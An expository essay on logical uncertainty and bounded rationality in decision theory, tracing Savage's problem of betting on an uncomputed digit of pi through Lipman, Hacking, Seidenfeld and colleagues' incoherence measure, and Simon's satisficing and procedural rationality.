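# Logical uncertainty and bounded rationality in decision theory

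## The problem of betting on an uncomputed digit

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose between options when the outcomes are uncertain. The standard advice is to multiply the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, add these up, and choose the option with the highest total. This works well enough for uncertainty about the weather or the next card in a deck, but it has problems with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical or logical fact that already follows from what the agent knows. For example, a child who has learned the rules of multiplication may not know what 487 times 692 is, even though the rules determine the answer.

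Bounded rationality is rationality as it applies to real agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that organisms could achieve with the information and computational capacities they have. Logical uncertainty is the part of that subject in which the agent has all the information it needs but hasn't done the reasoning to reach the answer.

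The American statistician Leonard Savage set out one of the standard versions of decision theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he listed for an audience of philosophers the things about his theory that still puzzled him. One of them concerned a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the prize were $50 and the computer time cost $80. Savage recognized that computing the digit is wasteful when it costs more than the prize, and he thought some departures from his theory inevitable and some even "laudable". He asked whether anyone could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He was inclined to expect a paradox but could not demonstrate one.

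The journal garbled this passage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints it from Savage's draft instead. *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (園 2001), a Japanese commentary by Shintarō Sono, reproduces the article paragraph by paragraph, including the garbled sentence. Sono writes that he cannot make out the grammar, but he guesses at the paradox. A person who counts the cost of thinking must also count the cost of thinking about that cost, and so on without end. And a person who wanted an exact estimate of what a calculation would cost might have to follow it step by step, and would then already have the digit when he decided that finding it cost too much.

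### The terms of the theory

Savage described a choice by means of states, acts and consequences. A state is a full description of how the relevant part of the world might be. In the article that 園 reproduces, Savage put it informally as a possible list of answers to all the questions that might bear on the decision. A consequence is what happens to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates this with a distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy before knowing whether it will rain:

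| | Buy 700 loaves | Buy 800 loaves | Buy 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

The rows are states, the columns are acts and the dollar amounts are consequences. The distributor should buy 700 loaves if he knows it will rain and 900 if he knows it will stay dry. Since he knows neither, he needs a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each state. People also have credences about mathematics, or at least talk as if they do. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks what the 10^100th digit of π is and suggests that most readers will give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10.

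The theory also needs utilities, numbers for how much the agent values each consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows where such numbers can come from. Take someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who would just as soon have Bangkok as a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the credence in the state times the utility of what the act brings about there:

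EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to the distributor. If his credence in rain is 1/2, the expected utilities of buying 700, 800 and 900 loaves are 21.00, 21.50 and 21.75, so he should buy 900. If his credence in rain rises to 7/10, the expected utilities become 21.00, 20.50 and 19.85, so he should buy 700.

An agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Two of these laws are that the credence that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of the credences in each, and that the credence in the set of all states is 1. A distributor with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain is coherent. If he instead has credence 0.6 in each, he is incoherent, and a bookmaker can exploit him. He will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and another $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it does not, so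 he spends $12 and gets back $10. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose him money whatever happens.

Savage meant the theory as a standard by which a person can "police his own potential decisions" and revise the ones that conflict. He conceded that it has very limited validity as psychology. Observing that nobody computes remote digits before betting on them therefore doesn't solve the π problem, because Savage wanted to know whether a person who skips the computation has made a mistake.

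### Why the theory takes omniscience for granted

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. The distributor's table does not include this assumption explicitly. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) traces it to the word "consistent" in economists' usual definition of a state as a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be.

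Suppose an agent knows the axioms of arithmetic, the rules of inference and the definition of π, and must bet on a digit of π that is in fact 7.

1. Whatever the agent knows is true in all of its states, so the axioms and the definition hold in every one of them. Each state is complete, so it includes some answer to the question about the digit. Each state is also consistent, and no answer except 7 is consistent with the axioms. The digit is therefore 7 in every state.
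2. The set of all states has probability 1. The agent's credence that the digit is 7 must then be 1, and its credence in each of the other nine digits must be 0.
3. Expected utility uses these credences as weights. The agent must therefore treat a bet on 7 as a sure win and a bet on any other digit as money thrown away.

The argument includes no account of how the agent found the digit. By this standard, someone who honestly reports a credence of 1/10 in each digit is incoherent, however sensible the report sounds. The Dutch book argument leads to the same conclusion. Such a person will pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if the digit is 3, but there is no consistent state in which that ticket pays. A seller who has done the calculation can sell nine such tickets, one for each wrong digit, and make $9 without risk. This is a Dutch book by the definition, because the buyer's loss is certain *whatever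 happens*. A seller who somehow knew tomorrow's weather could also take money from the bread distributor, but that would not be a Dutch book, because there is a consistent state in which the weather favors the distributor.

Another oddity is that the theory requires Savage's bettor to act on the result of a calculation that, under the same theory, has no value to him. His credence that the digit is 7 is already 1, so he would learn nothing from computing it and would not pay a cent to have it computed.

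Savage thought that the π example, if anything, understated the trouble. He asked his audience to imagine composing a ten-word telegram. The list of possible telegrams is finite, and the writer can dismiss almost all of them at once. Yet a friend may still suggest a clear improvement that the writer, despite his best efforts, never thought of. The difficulty is that the search is too large for anyone to finish, even though it involves no theorem. An advantage of the digit example is that everyone would agree on the right answer if somebody found it.

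### Lipman's box

Lipman's own example is more convenient than Savage's, because it offers a choice with definite sums attached. An agent may have either $100 or a box. The experimenter tells the agent that the box contains f(1) dollars, and writes the definition of f on a blackboard:

- f(x) = 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x;
- f(x) = 200 otherwise.

The box is empty if the 10,000th digit is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Lipman stipulates that f(1) = 200, so the box holds $200. The agent is not told this, but it has the definition in front of it. Lipman adds that, in case the agent doesn't remember what a square root is, we can suppose there is a pile of mathematics textbooks next to the blackboard.

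In Savage's terms, taking the money is an act that yields $100 in every state. Taking the box yields nothing in any state where f(1) = 0 and $200 in all the others. But f(1) = 0 is mathematically false, so no consistent state contains it, and the box yields $200 in every state. The theory therefore treats the box as equivalent to $200 in cash, and the model doesn't represent the uncertainty that any real person would feel in front of that blackboard.

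The omniscient agent and the ordinary person will often make the same choice here. Someone who gives each digit a credence of 1/10, and who values money in proportion to its amount, expects the box to be worth 0.9 × $200 = $180, and takes it too. But the two still disagree about what the box is worth, so their choices can differ when the sure sum goes up. If the alternative is $190 in cash, the omniscient agent still takes the box and the person with credences of 1/10 takes the cash. Their choices can also differ when the ordinary person is cautious. Someone who needs $100 tonight for the rent, and cannot risk going home with nothing, may well take the money. By the standard theory, this person has turned down a certain $200 in favour of a certain $100, which looks foolish, although most people would call the choice prudent.

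The same example shows why the wording of a problem can matter. The definition on the blackboard, combined with the definition of a square root, determines the contents of the box just as fully as a label reading "this box contains $200". An omniscient agent would respond to both in the same way, but a real person takes the box with the label and hesitates over the one with the formula. Economists call this a framing effect, meaning that the form of the information changes the choice. Lipman argues that at least some framing effects can be explained entirely by the fact that people have not worked out everything their information implies.

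### Three ways of not knowing the answer

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage at the same symposium with *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). According to 園, Savage had gone through an early draft of the reply line by line. Hacking wanted a theory of probability in which a person could sensibly say "my credence that this digit is 1 is about a tenth." He also distinguished three situations in which a person doesn't know a mathematical fact, and saw that Savage's phrase about the cost of thinking fits only some of them.

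Savage's bettor knows an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that is sure to deliver the answer, but finds it expensive to run. The same is usually true of Lipman's box. Anyone who has learned the pencil-and-paper method for extracting square roots one digit at a time could in principle reach the 10,000th digit. Doing so by hand would take far more than $200 worth of anybody's time, while a modern computer finishes almost at once. The cost depends on the machine, but it does exist, and one can at least imagine a theory that subtracts it from the prize.

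A person who knows no algorithm for computing π is in a different position. Many people know that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter but have never seen a formula that produces its digits. Such a person cannot weigh the effort of the calculation against the prize, because he does not know what calculation to do. He would first have to discover a method or find someone to teach him, and nobody can tell him in advance how much work a discovery would take. Under Savage's theory, his credence in the correct digit should still be 1, because the digit follows from the definition he knows.

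Finally, no algorithm can settle some classes of questions. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of premises and every statement in the standard language of logic, whether the statement follows from the premises. If it does follow, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof. If it does not, the search may go on forever without revealing that no proof exists. More computing power does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related result by Kelly and Schulte (1995) that a rule of disbelieving any claim logically inconsistent with the evidence is unworkable even for an agent with unlimited computational resources, unless the agent is omniscient to begin with. Yet Savage's postulates require the correct credence in these cases, just as they do for the digits of π.

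Whether someone who bets on a digit without computing it has made a mistake depends largely on how one defines rationality. Savage treated decision theory as an extension of logic, adding criteria for decision to the rules that keep a person's beliefs consistent. On this view, someone who bets on the wrong digit makes much the same kind of mistake as someone who contradicts himself. Herbert Simon located rationality in the reasoning process by which an agent gets from a problem to an answer. On his account, a person who has not yet found the digit is simply partway through that process.

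## Savage's view: decision theory as an extension of logic

Logic helps a person check whether one of his beliefs follows from another. It is much less useful to a merchant deciding whether to insure a ship, because nothing he knows implies that the ship will sink or that it will arrive. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called the implications of ordinary logic "meager" for anyone facing uncertainty. He wanted to extend logic to such cases, using principles as acceptable as those of logic.

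One natural way to try this is to generalise implication. Some statements imply another outright, and perhaps others imply it only to a degree, which one could look for rules to fix. John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap both worked on theories of this sort. Savage thought the method roundabout, because people ultimately want a way to choose between courses of action. A merchant who learned that his evidence supports a safe voyage to degree 0.9 would still need a rule for using that number to decide about insurance. Savage said he would welcome a notion of partial implication that connected well with decisions, but he couldn't see how anyone would find one except by studying decisions. So he started with choices and derived degrees of belief from them.

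Savage attributed to Keynes and Carnap the view that two people who reason properly from the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. He believed that this does not correspond even roughly with reality. He admitted that he had no strong argument for his pessimism, and insisted only that the burden of proof lay with the other side. His own principles allow two people to hold different credences about the same ship, as long as each person's choices are consistent.

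This freedom does not extend to mathematics. In a footnote, Savage pointed out that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition (one that can be proved or disproved). Two reasonable people can look at the same sky and give rain credences of 0.2 and 0.7, but neither may give a wrong digit of π a credence of even 0.01. Savage therefore doubted that the mathematician George Pólya, who wanted a theory of the probability of mathematical conjectures, could make his programme fully formal. He noted that Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician from whom he took most of his view of probability, seemed more optimistic.

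### Where mathematics fits badly

Savage knew in 1954 that mathematics was an awkward case. He called whatever a person is uncertain about a "world", and his examples range from a single egg to the whole history of the universe. They include the complete decimal expansion of π, which he described as a little anomalous because a person could in principle find out anything about it by thinking hard enough. For example, a circle of radius 1 fits inside a square with sides of length 2, so its area, π, must be less than 4. Shapes that fit more closely inside and around the circle give π to any desired accuracy.

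Savage's treatment of another kind of ignorance shows why the anomaly is hard to remove. A man making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, on top of them. If he is uncertain only about the egg's condition, there are two states, one for a good egg and one for a rotten egg. If he also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage uses four states, combining the two conditions of the egg with the two possible answers to that question. He thought it obvious that this solution works in full generality.

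Savage's method of listing states doesn't work for arithmetic if the states have to be consistent. Suppose the man in the omelet example sells eggs wholesale and isn't sure whether 487 crates at $692 each come to $337,004. Using the same method, he would list one state in which they do and another in which they come to something else. The second contradicts the rules of multiplication, so it isn't a state. Unlike the omelet question, the question about the crates therefore has only one possible answer in the sense that Savage's theory requires.

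### Policing one's own choices

Savage modelled his postulates for decisions on logic. Logic is only a crude description of how people think. If people believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply, nobody would need to study mathematics, and anyone could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Logic is more useful as a set of criteria for finding and removing inconsistencies among one's beliefs. Savage wanted to use his postulates to find and remove inconsistencies among one's own choices and, where possible, to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones.

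Savage's first postulate is that a person's preferences put acts in order. For any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if he does not prefer f to g and does not prefer g to h, then he does not prefer f to h. Someone who prefers a swim to a shower, a shower to a beer, and a beer to a swim breaks the postulate, because his preferences are circular. Savage conceded that he couldn't refute a person who said that circular preferences suited his taste. He could only report that when he caught himself in such a circle, he felt much as he did on finding that his beliefs contradicted each other, and that he never found it difficult to reverse one of the preferences.

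This appeal to introspection is fairly convincing for three preferences that one can hold in mind at once, but less so for remote digits. Someone who bets on 3 and then learns that the digit is 7 will change his bet, but he'll probably feel that he has learned a fact, like the result of a race, rather than caught himself in a contradiction. Savage concedes that detecting inconsistencies takes work when he says that logic can do it "with sufficient trouble", but his postulates contain no term for that work.

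### The sure-thing principle

Savage based his second postulate on a principle that he illustrated with a businessman who is considering buying a piece of property. The businessman thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy without waiting to find out who wins. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. Apart from the ordering of preferences, he knew of no other principle of decision beyond logic that people accept so readily.

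To state it formally he had to avoid words like "knew", which the theory does not define. He used the fact that if two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, those states give no reason to prefer one act to the other. Consider four acts:

| Act | Republican wins | Democrat wins |
|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | nothing |
| g | a weekend at the seaside | nothing |
| f′ | $100 | $50 |
| g′ | a weekend at the seaside | $50 |

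Acts f and g differ only if the Republican wins, and so do f′ and g′. A person who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′. Expected utility has this property because the column for the Democrat adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison.

Savage called an event null, or virtually impossible to a person, if changing what happens in it never affects any of the person's preferences. One of his first theorems is that the empty event, which contains no states, is null. The postulates therefore require an agent to ignore the wrong digits of π. No consistent state contains a wrong digit, so a bet on one is a bet on the empty event, and the agent may not pay even a cent for it if the prize is a million dollars.

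Savage also postulated that learning which event has happened does not change how a person ranks consequences. An apparent counterexample is someone packing for a picnic who prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket until he hears that the picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage replied that owning a racket is not a consequence in his sense. The consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach without shade, twiddling a new racket while everybody else swims. Describing what happens to the person fully enough removes the problem, but it also makes the list of consequences much longer.

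### From choices to numbers

The remaining postulates turn preferences into probabilities. Suppose a person is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and we offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with fresh ones afterwards, so that he has nothing else at stake. If he picks the brown egg, Savage says that it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is, and we don't need to ask him how confident he feels.

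This only works if he would make the same pick for a different prize, so Savage made that a postulate. He saw that real people might break it, since a man may not bother to think carefully for a penny and then change his mind when the prize goes up to a dollar. Savage dealt with this by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", which he admitted was far from the truth in complicated situations. He also mentioned treating calculation as an act that the person must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to an endless regress. His challenge to the philosophers thirteen years later reopened a question that he had set aside in the book.

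So far the person can only rank events as more or less probable. To get numbers, suppose he has a coin that he considers fair. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 sequences, all equally probable to him. We can ask whether he would rather stake the dollar on the brown egg being rotten or on the tosses producing a sequence from some chosen set. If he prefers betting on the egg to betting on any 204 sequences, and prefers betting on any 205 sequences to betting on the egg, his probability that the egg is rotten lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.199 and 0.200. More tosses narrow the interval as far as we like. Instead of a fair coin, Savage's actual postulate requires only that the person can divide the world into events so unlikely that changing what happens in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference.

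The payoff is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy the postulates has preferences that fit a formula. There is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit, such that:

the person does not prefer f to g  ⇔  Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≤ Σ P(s) u(g(s))

Here s runs over the states, and f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. (With infinitely many states, a more general definition of expected value replaces the sums.) The theorem requires only that the person's choices be consistent, since consistent choices already determine the numbers. He does not need to do any multiplication, or even to have heard of probability.

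The theorem's history also provides an example of the problem it leaves open. In 1954, Savage discussed whether to assume a limit on how good or bad a consequence can be. He thought the assumption reasonable but mathematically awkward, and proposed leaving it out of the theory. In a footnote to the 1972 edition, he said that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since discovered, to his surprise, that the postulates already imply it. Savage had written the seven postulates without knowing one of their main consequences, though by the standard of his own theory he should have been certain of it from the start. It would be strange to call his uncertainty irrational, and stranger to say that he should have refused to bet on the question until he had a proof.

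The postulates also do not show how to repair an inconsistency after somebody finds one. Savage imagines a person who thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also that getting at least four heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because 6 of the 32 results have at least four heads and 8 begin with two heads. Most people would feel surer of the equal probabilities, so they would keep those and drop the other opinion. Savage agreed that people do this, but he had no account of what makes one probability surer than another. He considered giving probabilities to probabilities but rejected the idea, partly because one could average them into a single number, which would serve the same purpose as the original probability.

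### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory is about a person who makes only one decision in his life. He considers everything that might ever happen and every possible policy for responding to it, then picks one policy. Savage connected this with the proverb "Look before you leap" and called it "utterly ridiculous" as a task for a human being. People cannot plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way, even after cutting the problem down to the narrowest reasonable size. He still defended the principle as the right subject to study, because a person who crosses his bridges when he comes to them is dividing his life into problems small enough for him to apply the principle to each one.

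Savage called these reduced problems small worlds. A small world leaves out some distinctions between states. If the large world is a dozen eggs, each of which may be rotten, it has 2^12 = 4,096 states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can use a world with two states, each combining 2,048 of the original ones. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a small world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* builds on these remarks, calling a world small if it is always feasible to consider every contingency before acting, and large if some contingencies cannot be considered in advance. The paper argues that decision theory of Savage's kind is valid only in small worlds, so it cannot be a general answer to the problem of rational choice.

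Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all of his postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities. He discusses a man called Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. The car looks like a definite consequence, but its value to Jones depends on whether he manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm. Suppose that Jones gives the vacation a probability of 1/2, and that the car is worth 3 units of utility to him if he goes and 1 unit if he stays at home. We offer him the car as a prize for guessing correctly whether he will go. Guessing that he will go has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, and guessing that he won't has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. If we wrongly treat the car as a fixed prize, his bets will seem to show that he gives the vacation a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 3/4. Savage thought such errors unlikely, but he couldn't find a usable test for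 them.

Small worlds don't solve the problem of logical omniscience, even though Savage restricted the theory to them because people cannot think everything through. The restriction reduces the number of distinctions a person must consider, but a mathematical problem can be hard even when it involves very few. Lipman's box needs only two columns, one for an empty box and one for a box with $200, but one of the columns is inconsistent and the person doesn't know which. Chess combines both difficulties, since the number of possible games is enormous and the rules already determine which moves are best.

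### Measuring the incoherence

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane defend Savage's ideal by accepting its most uncomfortable consequence, that a person with a credence of 1/10 that a given digit of π has a given value is incoherent. They keep the definition of coherence and measure how incoherent he is. This is much closer to ordinary practice than simply calling him irrational. An engineer, for example, may keep a slightly short ruler if she knows how short it is.

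Suppose an agent names a price P at which he will either buy or sell a ticket, and that the ticket is worth c dollars, where c is a constant that mathematics fixes. For a ticket on a mathematical statement, c is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If P is above c, someone who knows c can sell him the ticket and make P − c. If P is below c, that person can buy the ticket from him and make c − P. The agent's sure loss on a one-dollar ticket is therefore:

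neutral rate of incoherence = |c − P|

The rate is called "neutral" because it divides the loss by the total that both sides of a bet risk, and so favours neither side. When a one-dollar ticket sells at price P, the buyer risks P and the seller risks 1 − P, so the total is one dollar.

A credence of 1/10 can be a small error or a very large one. If the digit is 7, a credence of 1/10 that it is 3 has a rate of |0 − 0.1| = 0.1, while a credence of 1/10 that it is 7 has a rate of |1 − 0.1| = 0.9. The Dutch book with nine tickets on the wrong digits earns $9 on a total face value of $90. A smarter bookie would buy a single $10 ticket on 7 from the agent for $1 and collect $10, which earns the same $9 on a face value of only $10.

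When an agent has several credences, his rate is the largest sure loss anybody can inflict on him, divided by the total face value of the tickets. In the three authors' example, exactly one of three states must obtain, and the agent's credence in each is 0.5. If someone sells him a one-dollar ticket on each state, he pays $1.50 and gets back $1.00, because exactly one ticket wins. He loses $0.50 on $3.00 of tickets, a rate of 1/6.

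No other combination of tickets does better. Each of his prices differs by exactly 1/6 from the coherent credences (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so under those credences his expected loss on any collection of tickets is at most 1/6 of their total face value. A loss he suffers in every state cannot exceed his expected loss, so 1/6 is the maximum. By the same measure, the bread distributor with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a rate of 0.1.

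### Reasoning from incoherent credences

In logic, a single contradiction is a disaster because everything follows from it. One might worry that an incoherent agent is in the same position, and that once his credences add up to 1.5 he may as well choose any further number he likes. Seidenfeld and his co-authors show that this is not so. The agent can price a new bet with its pseudo-expectation, which means that he puts his credences into the usual formula for expected value even though they don't add up to 1:

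PE(X) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are his credences in the three states, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are what the bet X pays in each.

A bet that pays $3 in the first state, $1 in the second and nothing in the third has a pseudo-expectation of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = $2. The agent could already get the same payoffs for $2 by buying three tickets that each pay $1 in the first state and one that pays $1 in the second. Any Dutch book that includes the new bet can therefore be made from the original tickets alone, so selling him the bet for $2 gives a gambler no new way to make money from him, and the rate stays at 1/6.

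The argument depends on counting the new bet as its four component tickets. Suppose the agent buys a ticket worth $1 if the first or second state obtains, at its pseudo-expectation of $1, and the usual ticket on the third state for $0.50. The agent again pays $1.50 and gets back $1.00. If we count the combined ticket as two tickets, the rate is 0.50/3 = 1/6, as before. If we count it as a single dollar of face value, the rate is 0.50/2 = 1/4, although the agent has paid the same amount for the same payoffs. The guarantee that pseudo-expectations never raise the rate holds under the first way of counting.

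This matters more for mathematics than for the three states. An agent who notices that his three credences add up to 1.5 can become coherent by replacing them with thirds. But if an agent has a credence of 1/10 in each possible value of the digit, his credences already add up to 1, and he can repair them only by finding the digit. Until he does, pseudo-expectations give him a disciplined way to keep reasoning with the credences he has.

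### Estimating 2/π by chance

People who do calculations professionally routinely reason this way. In a Monte Carlo calculation, they estimate a fixed quantity by running random trials and counting the results. For example, if you drop a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines spaced one needle-length apart, it crosses a line with probability 2/π, or about 0.6366. You can therefore estimate 2/π by dropping a needle many times, or simulating the drops on a computer, and calculating the fraction that cross.

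A statistician would normally treat the chance of crossing as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Suppose she starts with her credence spread evenly over that interval, which makes her estimate 0.5. After 100 drops with 60 crossings, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, moves her estimate to 61/102, or about 0.598. After 1,000 drops with 630 crossings, it would be 631/1,002, or about 0.630. If we treat each estimate as her price for a ticket worth 2/π dollars, her neutral rate falls from 0.137 to 0.039 and then to 0.007. Unlucky drops could raise the rate for a while, but enough drops will almost certainly bring it close to zero.

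By Savage's standard, this sensible procedure is pointless, because a coherent statistician is certain of the value of 2/π before she drops the needle. If she simulates the drops on a computer with a known program and starting value, she should also know the number of crossings in advance.

The statistician I. J. Good had suggested a way around this kind of difficulty, using an imaginary assistant called the Statistician's Stooge. The Stooge runs the procedure and passes on only part of what he knows. He can report that a coin of unknown bias came up heads 60 times out of 100, without mentioning that the bias is 2/π or which random numbers he used. The statistician then has the ordinary problem of estimating a coin's bias. As far as she knows, the bias could be anything, so her spread of credence is coherent.

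Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane find the device unsatisfactory. The person estimating 2/π knows that this is the number she is estimating. The Stooge makes her credences coherent by hiding that fact, and they become incoherent again as soon as he tells her. It is also unclear why someone who has the information should adopt the opinions of someone who lacks it. We usually think that a person should use all her evidence, but here she has to ignore even what question she is trying to answer. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane instead let her keep everything she knows, admit that her credences about 2/π are incoherent, and use the simulation to make them less so.

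### What the measure leaves out

This defends Savage better than insisting that everyone compute the digit does. It explains why a credence of 0.99 in a true theorem is better than one of 0.6, although both are incoherent. It also shows how an ideal nobody can meet can still be useful, because people can get closer to it. And it doesn't require weakening the laws of probability, a change the authors oppose.

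But an agent can't use the rate alone to decide how much to calculate, because it measures only the quality of his credences. Savage's bettor could reduce his rate to zero by spending $80 on computer time to win a $50 prize. The rate would fall by the same amount if the computer time cost a cent, or if the prize were a million dollars, because |c − P| includes neither figure. To decide when to stop, he would have to combine the rate with something else, such as a price for calculation.

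An agent also cannot use the rate as a guide while calculating, because working out |c − P| requires c, which the agent doesn't know. In the example with three states, the agent can find the problem by doing arithmetic on his own credences. But a person with a credence of 1/10 that some digit is 3 cannot tell whether his rate is 0.1 or 0.9 until he has found the digit, and by then he no longer needs the rate. The rate works better as a score that someone who knows more could give him afterwards.

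On Savage's view, the agent should take Lipman's box over any sum below $200. A person with a credence of 0.9 that the box is full values it at $180, which is a pseudo-expectation. Since the box is in fact full, the neutral rate of his credence is |1 − 0.9| = 0.1, an error of $20 on a $200 box. The error does no harm when the alternative is $100, but it costs him $10 when the alternative is $190. Whether he should have spent the evening with the mathematics textbooks to avoid that loss depends on how much he valued the evening.

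## Simon's and Arrow's view: rationality as a process of computation

Savage's postulates apply to choices a person has already made, but Herbert Simon wanted a theory of what the person does before choosing. According to Daston's *Simon and the Sirens* (2015), Simon later pointed out that the idea of bounded rationality was already present in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), his revised dissertation. He stated it more formally in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he argued that limits on calculation belong among the constraints of a problem.

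Simon thought that a limit on how much an animal can calculate is part of the problem it faces, just as a limit on how fast it can run is, so part of what we call the environment may lie inside the animal's own skin. Suppose a person must bet on a digit of π by tonight but would need at least a year to compute it. He can no more compute the digit in time than run a mile in a minute, so a theory that requires him to compute it does not apply to him.

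### Settling for something satisfactory

Simon knew of no evidence that people facing complicated choices work out expected utilities, or could, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at it than the conscious mind. In his simplest model, outcomes have only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house may regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. The person decides as follows:

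1. He picks out a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory.
2. He looks for an act whose possible outcomes, as far as he can tell, all belong to that set.
3. He takes the first such act he finds and stops looking.

Simon later called this way of choosing "satisficing." One objection is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers for a house often come one at a time, and the seller must answer each before he hears the next, so he needs to know what price to hold out for. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best such price on each day is the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting.

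Suppose that the seller has three days, that the best offer each day is equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and that he must sell by the third day. The third day's offer is worth $16,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse $14,000 and accept $16,000 or more. Waiting until the second day is therefore worth an average of (18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000)/3, or about $16,667, so on the first day he should accept only $18,000.

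This calculation requires the probability of every offer on every future day, which a seller rarely knows. Simon expected a real seller to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until he gets one he accepts, without calculating any probabilities. Aspiration levels generally rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, which tends to bring the search to an end. Simon also considered a more exact theory, in which one could calculate how long an organism should search given the cost of searching, but he didn't adopt it because organisms generally don't know this cost.

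### Chess

The seller is uncertain about the world, because nothing he knows determines tomorrow's offers. A chess player's uncertainty is partly logical. The rules determine whether each position is won, drawn or lost with best play, but a player may be able to tell only that a position is "won or drawn." Simon distinguished positions that are in fact won from "clearly won" positions, which the player can recognise as won.

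Suppose White is choosing his 20th move. He tentatively picks one that leads to a clearly won position if Black plays in a certain way, and then checks Black's other replies. If they all lead to positions he recognises as won, he plays the move; otherwise he tries another. He doesn't have to give each position a numerical value or find the best move, because any winning move will do.

Simon tried a method of this kind on only two positions from the middle of a game. There are about 10^24 legal sequences of eight moves by each player, and he needed to examine fewer than 100 of them in each position. He acknowledged that this reduction depends on chess players' ability to recognise a good share of the won positions.

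In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon cited better evidence from later studies of expert chess players by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and by Simon's own laboratory at Carnegie-Mellon. The experts seldom considered as many as 100 branches before moving. They remembered many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them, and they stopped searching when a move seemed good enough for what they hoped to get from the position. Apart from catalogues of openings, chess books also mostly explain what to look for in a position and which calculations to make, since nobody can list the best moves.

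### Two meanings of "rational"

In the 1976 paper, Simon named two ideas that he thought economists and psychologists had confused by calling both "rationality". Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals, given the constraints of the situation. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation.

He illustrated this with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that provides enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Once we fix the requirements and the prices and contents of the foods, only one diet is substantively rational, whether a person works it out or finds it by luck. Procedural rationality depends on how the person searched, such as by using the simplex algorithm, a standard method for such problems, or by trying combinations at random.

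The distinction matters most when nobody can find the best answer in time. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would need nearly two years to check them all. Much faster methods exist, but none is known to be fast in every case. Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. He thought a theory of rationality for the salesman should describe efficient procedures for finding good routes, and that computational mathematics already was such a theory.

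Simon also saw that the efficiency of a calculation matters because reasoners are limited. An omniscient being would immediately know every consequence of its premises. Savage's theory assumes such a being, at least where mathematics is concerned.

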